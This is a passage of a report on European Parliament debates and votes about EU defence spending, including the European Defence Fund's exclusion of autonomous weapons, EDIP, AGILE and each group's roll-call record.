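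All twelve of the Greens' amendments then failed. Five concerned the ethics article. Another, which would have added text to the paragraph that contains the exclusion, lost by 162 votes to 477, with 57 abstentions. An amendment to the article on how the Commission adopts the yearly programmes lost by 153 to 497. The Greens' best result was 179 votes, for a change to the rules on choosing the independent experts, whom the Commission recruits partly through defence ministries. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2021) records that Parliament's President declared the text approved without amendments on 29 April.

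The Left objected to the Fund's existence, whatever its conditions. In a statement on the website of GUE/NGL, the group's former name, the Belgian member Marc Botenga said that the money should go to health and public services, and that Europe already had enough weapons. Özlem Demirel, from Germany, argued that Article 41(2) of the EU Treaty forbids military spending from the EU budget and that the Commission had evaded it by calling the Fund industrial policy. The article bars the budget from paying for operations with military or defence implications, and supporters can reply that developing a product is not an operation.

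The Greens/EFA (2021) criticised the Fund's "very weak ethics mechanism" but did not oppose all joint spending on arms. They preferred a pool of national money that would also cover purchases, maintenance and training. Krasnodębski responded to fears that the Fund would take defence away from governments by saying it was "not the first step to create a European army" (AFP, *European Parliament approves 7.9-bn-euro defence fund*, 2021).

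### The clause since 2021

The European Parliament and Council have amended the Fund's rules twice without changing the exclusion clause. In February 2024 they added €1.5 billion for strategic technologies, which raised the total to €9.453 billion. In December 2025 they opened the Fund to Ukraine, so the clause also applies to Ukrainian companies seeking funding.

The December amendment also lets governments move some of the EU money allotted to them into the Fund, where the exclusion applies to it. A project can instead combine a grant from the Fund with one from another EU programme, but each grant follows its own programme's rules. The exclusion therefore does not extend to other EU defence laws unless they contain their own. Any successor to the Fund in the 2028–2034 budget would also need its own exclusion, because the present regulation covers spending only until the end of 2027.

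## The dispute over military spending from the EU budget

The European Defence Fund pays only for developing weapons. Since 2023 the EU has also subsidised ammunition production and joint purchases, and in late 2025 Parliament approved two more laws on defence spending. One created the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), which has €1.5 billion to strengthen arms manufacturing, including €300 million for Ukraine. According to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament approves European defence programme*, EDIP projects must involve at least four member states, and no more than 35% of a product's components may come from outside the EU and its close partners. The other opened existing EU programmes for research, digital technology and transport to defence projects.

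The Left calls this spending the militarisation of the EU budget. It opposes the spending on legal grounds and also raises objections about who loses the money, who receives it, who supervises it and whether it makes Europe safer. The groups that support the spending reject the legal argument but concede some of the other objections.

### What Article 41(2) forbids

In 2021, Özlem Demirel of The Left cited Article 41(2) of the EU Treaty against the Fund. The article requires the EU budget to pay the costs of the EU's foreign and security policy, except for spending on "operations having military or defence implications", which governments must cover themselves.

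Supporters read "operations" to mean missions, such as a naval patrol, not weapons development. Critics see the exception as part of a broader principle. They argue that governments kept military costs out of the common budget, so the Commission should not be able to use another part of the treaties to finance weapons.

The spending laws rest on other parts of the treaties. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) gives Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which covers support for industry, as the basis for AGILE, a new programme for defence innovation. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026) lists twelve articles as the basis for the law that opened EU programmes to defence. They cover subjects including the single market, transport, regional aid and research, and none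 concerns foreign or defence policy.

A law's legal basis has to match its aim and content, and the critics' argument on this point is stronger than their argument about the word "operations". The Council describes AGILE as a response to "urgent defence and security needs identified by Member States", which sounds more like a military purpose than an industrial one. But the money goes to small companies rather than armies, and helping small companies is ordinary industrial policy.

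The choice of article also affects Parliament's power. Parliament decides industrial laws jointly with the Council, but has little say over decisions under the foreign-policy chapter. MEPs who want more control over defence spending therefore have a reason to favour treating it as industrial policy, whatever they think of the legal argument.

### Money from civilian programmes

Marc Botenga, also of The Left, wanted the Fund's money to go to health and public services. The strongest support for his objection is that the law opening EU programmes to defence added no money, so extra spending on defence leaves less for something else. Rihards Kols, the Latvian ECR member who steered the law through Parliament, presented the lack of new money as an advantage. In the European Parliament's *MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*, he said that the law consolidated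 existing instruments "without creating new funding lines".

Governments can also redirect unspent cohesion funds, which mainly help poorer regions, according to CE Report's *European Parliament backs stronger EU defence industry support*. The loss to civilian purposes may be limited, because some of the money might have gone unused and a railway bridge strong enough for tanks also carries passenger trains.

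The objection does not apply to AGILE. Its entire €115 million comes from existing defence and space programmes, according to the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*.

Supporters reply that joint spending saves public money. In the European Parliament's *Report on tackling barriers to the single market for defence* (2026), Tobias Cremer, a German S&D member, cited an estimate by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, that closer cooperation could save up to 30% of annual defence spending. EU governments spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, so the saving could reach about €100 billion a year, many times the cost of EDIP. But the saving would depend on governments giving up separate national purchases, and in 2022 they bought only 18% of their equipment jointly, against an agreed benchmark of 35%.

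Renew's Lucia Yar, who drafted the Budgets Committee's opinion on defence readiness, also argued that EU-level investment could reduce duplication. The committee wanted the next long-term budget to support defence "without undermining long-term economic, social and territorial cohesion". It thus supported defence funding while treating the crowding out of other spending as a risk to manage. In the plenary debate on EDIP, several MEPs complained instead that €1.5 billion was too little (Agence Europe's *European Parliament lends its support to provisionnal agreement on EDIP*).

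### Arms companies and investors

Christophe Gomart, a French EPP member, wrote the European Parliament's *Report on European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025) after about 40 interviews. Rapporteurs must declare which lobbyists contributed to their texts, and his declaration lists four associations of arms manufacturers along with banks, investment funds and insurers, but no trade union, peace group or arms-control organisation. He had good reason to consult companies and lenders, since he was writing about how defence companies raise money, but critics can fairly say that he heard mostly from people who stood to gain.

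One passage in Gomart's draft is relevant to the financing of autonomous weapons, although it does not name them. Many investors refuse to finance "controversial weapons". Gomart wanted regulators to replace that term with "prohibited weapons", meaning only those that binding international conventions expressly ban, and wanted private investors to exclude no others. No convention bans autonomous weapons, so a policy of refusing to finance them would have been stricter than he wanted. He also proposed reviewing case by case whether investors with stricter policies should take part in European financing.

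This is hard to reconcile with Parliament's 2018 call for a ban, because it would have discouraged investors from avoiding these weapons before a treaty required them to. The Budgets Committee proposed a milder passage that dropped the demands on investors and acknowledged that the Commission had already changed the definition in its own rules.

The EPP's main reply is that Europe needs its own arms industry, so money for European manufacturers serves a public purpose. The group said in *EDIP* (2025) that the programme would direct investment into weapons that give European countries "full autonomy of action". Gomart cited a Commission figure that 78% of member states' defence procurement between February 2022 and June 2023 went outside the EU, two-thirds of it to the United States. A government that depends on foreign suppliers may need their permission to modify a weapon, or their help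 to keep it working. This risk is a reason to buy from European manufacturers, but it does not justify any particular price or profit.

### Agreement on weak scrutiny

Supporters of the spending also object to Parliament's lack of scrutiny over it. In 2025 the Council set up SAFE, a €150 billion facility that lends governments money for defence purchases, under a treaty article that gave Parliament no vote. Gomart's text regrets that this prevented Parliament from monitoring the funds, and the Budgets Committee's opinion "strongly condemns" the choice of article.

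Thijs Reuten, a Dutch S&D member, asked for more parliamentary oversight in the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025), the annual defence report. He wanted Parliament's powers to grow along with the EU's defence programmes.

The Left sees Parliament's weak control as one more reason not to fund arms from the EU budget, while the S&D, Renew and the EPP support the programmes and want Parliament to have more control over them. If Parliament gained that control, the objection about weak control would be much weaker, but the objections about Article 41(2) and civilian spending would remain.

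### Russia and the fear of an arms race

The arms-race objection is that when one side arms to feel safer, the other may feel threatened and arm in turn, leaving both poorer and no more secure. Most supporters of the spending answer by pointing to Russia. In his text, Reuten calls Russia "the primary and most significant threat" to the EU. He added that the Trump administration's wavering commitment to NATO left Europe more isolated, and that Europe's deterrence was too weak to stop Russia from testing European defences.

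The same text supports the critics on one point, stating that NATO and EU countries "collectively hold a strong conventional advantage over Russia". Their spending is also rising quickly. The report estimates EU defence spending at €381 billion for 2025, more than 10% above 2024. Reuten argued that total strength hides gaps in drones, electronic warfare and air defence, and that Russian forces have recent battlefield experience.

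The objection that EU military spending fuels an arms race cannot explain Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, when the EU had barely begun to finance weapons development. The objection is stronger when applied to particular technologies. If one army stops requiring human approval so that its weapons can react faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, even if they are already at war. A shortage of air defence does not settle whether Europe should remove human approval too.

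### Defence as a matter for nations

The Patriots, like Identity and Democracy (ID) before them, object to the EU's role in military spending rather than to the spending itself. They believe national governments should decide what to buy and with whom to cooperate, because those governments answer to their own voters for wars and armies. Better scrutiny or stricter ethical rules would not meet this objection, because the EU would still be making decisions that they think belong to nations.

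Reuten's annual report directly contradicted this view by calling for a European Defence Union and for majority voting instead of unanimity, except on military operations. In January 2026 the Patriots opposed the report by 79 votes to none, with one abstention.

The Patriots were much less united on money. In November 2025 they voted 58 to 18 against EDIP, but three weeks later they voted 49 to 20 for opening EU programmes to defence. French members account for much of the change. The number of French MEPs in favour rose from 33 to 61, and by the same arithmetic as in the drones vote, at least 18 of those 61 must have been Patriots. They may have found the later law easier to accept because it gave governments more freedom to use money already in the budget, whereas EDIP set up a new EU programme, but the roll calls do not record their reasons.

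The Patriots showed the same division in committee. When the Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) approved Gomart's report, a French and a Czech Patriot voted for it, an Italian voted against, and a Dutch and a Hungarian member abstained. Six days later the French member, Pierre-Romain Thionnet, and three other Patriots voted against Reuten's report. In the plenary, the Patriots then split 30 to 25 on Gomart's text, with 22 abstentions (HowTheyVote.eu's *European Defence Readiness 2030*). In March 2026 they split again, 19 to 21 with 22 abstentions, on large joint defence projects (HowTheyVote.eu's *Flagship European defence projects of common interest*).

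ECR shares part of the objection. One of its members was rapporteur for the law opening EU programmes to defence, and the group voted for the law by 66 to 2, but 55 of its 74 voting members abstained on the annual report. Kols answered fears about sovereignty by saying that the law gave governments "the flexibility and the tools to deliver". Reuten's report also acknowledged that EU defence reforms must balance national sovereignty with European coordination. The Patriots could reply that majority voting would let other governments overrule a country that disagreed.

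### Dissent in committee

Nobody attached a minority position to Reuten's annual report or to Cremer's report on the defence market, so neither report contains a written dissent on military AI from The Left, the Greens or the right-wing groups.

The committee roll calls show some disagreement within The Left. Botenga and France's Marina Mesure opposed Reuten's report, while Finland's Merja Kyllönen supported it. She had also voted for Gomart's report, which Botenga and Demirel opposed. Another Finnish member of the group, Jussi Saramo, voted for the Budgets Committee's opinion. Finland has a long border with Russia, which may explain why Kyllönen and Saramo were more willing to support defence measures.

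The Greens were also divided, but in the other direction. Three supported both reports in SEDE, while Rasmus Andresen and Kira Marie Peter-Hansen voted against the opinion in the Budgets Committee.

### Four votes compared

The table gives votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The figures come from HowTheyVote.eu: *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget* for the law that opened EU programmes to defence, *European Defence Industry Programme and a framework of measures* for EDIP, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* for the annual report, and *Acceleration of permit-granting for defence readiness projects* (2026) for the last column. That column covers a motion to reject a law on faster permits for defence projects, so votes for the motion were votes against the law.

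| Group | EU programmes opened to defence, Dec 2025 | EDIP, Nov 2025 | Annual report, Jan 2026 | Motion to reject faster permits, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 1–35–6 | 0–33–4 | 1–37–2 | 36–1–3 |
| Greens/EFA | 35–11–3 | 43–6–1 | 36–15–0 | 7–38–4 |
| S&D | 120–5–0 | 115–3–0 | 116–5–1 | 0–121–3 |
| Renew | 64–1–1 | 63–1–1 | 69–0–1 | 1–72–0 |
| EPP | 179–0–0 | 167–1–0 | 163–2–6 | 0–173–0 |
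| ECR | 66–2–5 | 48–3–21 | 7–12–55 | 4–71–1 |
| Patriots for Europe | 49–20–9 | 18–58–1 | 0–79–1 | 7–61–8 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 1–21–1 | 0–21–1 | 1–24–1 | 22–2–1 |
| Non-attached | 4–24–0 | 3–22–4 | 2–23–3 | 18–7–2 |
| **Total** | **519–119–25** | **457–148–33** | **395–197–70** | **95–546–22** |

The Greens and The Left both opposed the European Defence Fund in its early years, but most Greens took the opposite side from The Left in all four votes. The minority of Greens who sided with The Left was largest on the annual report, where 15 of the 51 who voted were against, and smallest on EDIP, where six were against. The Greens had not rejected joint arms spending in principle, so they could support later programmes without abandoning their criticism of the Fund.

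The S&D barely split. No more than six of its members departed from the group's line in any of the four votes, and its agreement index never fell below 0.92. Alex Agius Saliba of Malta voted against the first three measures and abstained on the motion to reject faster permits. The group was more divided over the Fund's rules in 2018 and 2019.

The Patriots were most united on the annual report, which called for more EU authority (index 0.98), and most divided on opening EU programmes to defence, which let governments redirect money (0.44). They voted 61 to 7 against rejecting the law on faster permits, siding with the EPP and the S&D. ESN, by contrast, voted with The Left all four times, although the two groups share almost no views on what an army is for.

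Russia's full-scale invasion has not broadened the majority for a common defence policy, even though spending laws now pass easily. In December 2018 Parliament adopted the annual report by 376 votes to 215, with 41 abstentions, according to Parltrack. That was 59.5% in favour, compared with 59.7% in January 2026. The texts and the membership had both changed, so individual parties may still have shifted.

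### AGILE and the 2028–2034 budget

AGILE, the programme for agile and rapid defence innovation, became law within seven months of the Commission proposing it on 26 March 2026. Tonino Picula of the S&D and Ivars Ijabs of Renew were the European Parliament's rapporteurs, and negotiators had a deal by mid-July (Cuomo, *More innovation in EU defence*, 2026). Parliament approved it by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield*, 2026). The Council completed the programme's adoption on 12 October (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026).

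AGILE will run throughout 2027. It offers small companies and start-ups fast grants and access to testing, including for adapting civilian technology to military use. The European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026) lists AI among the eligible technologies, alongside quantum computing, robotics, cyber capabilities and space systems. AI projects will compete with projects in these other fields for the €115 million. The European Defence Fund's exclusion of autonomous weapons does not automatically apply to AGILE.

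The ECR Group welcomed a faster and "more industry-driven" approach in *ECR welcomes Parliament position on AGILE Programme to speed up defence innovation*, and singled out AI and unmanned systems. Other EU money may also support military AI. The industry committee approved a version of the law opening EU programmes to defence in which the Digital Europe programme would help set up and run "AI factories", large computing centres, for defence-related models.

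The Commission's proposed budget for 2028–2034 would provide €115.7 billion for defence and space, or about €16.5 billion a year, although some of that would go to civilian space projects. The total is five times as much as in the current period and about a thousand times AGILE's funding. Another €15.7 billion would go to transport links that armies can use. The budget requires unanimous agreement among the governments and Parliament's consent. The €115.7 billion does not include a separate amount for military AI, and the Budgets Committee criticised the Commission for not breaking down the defence money in enough detail for MEPs to make an informed decision.
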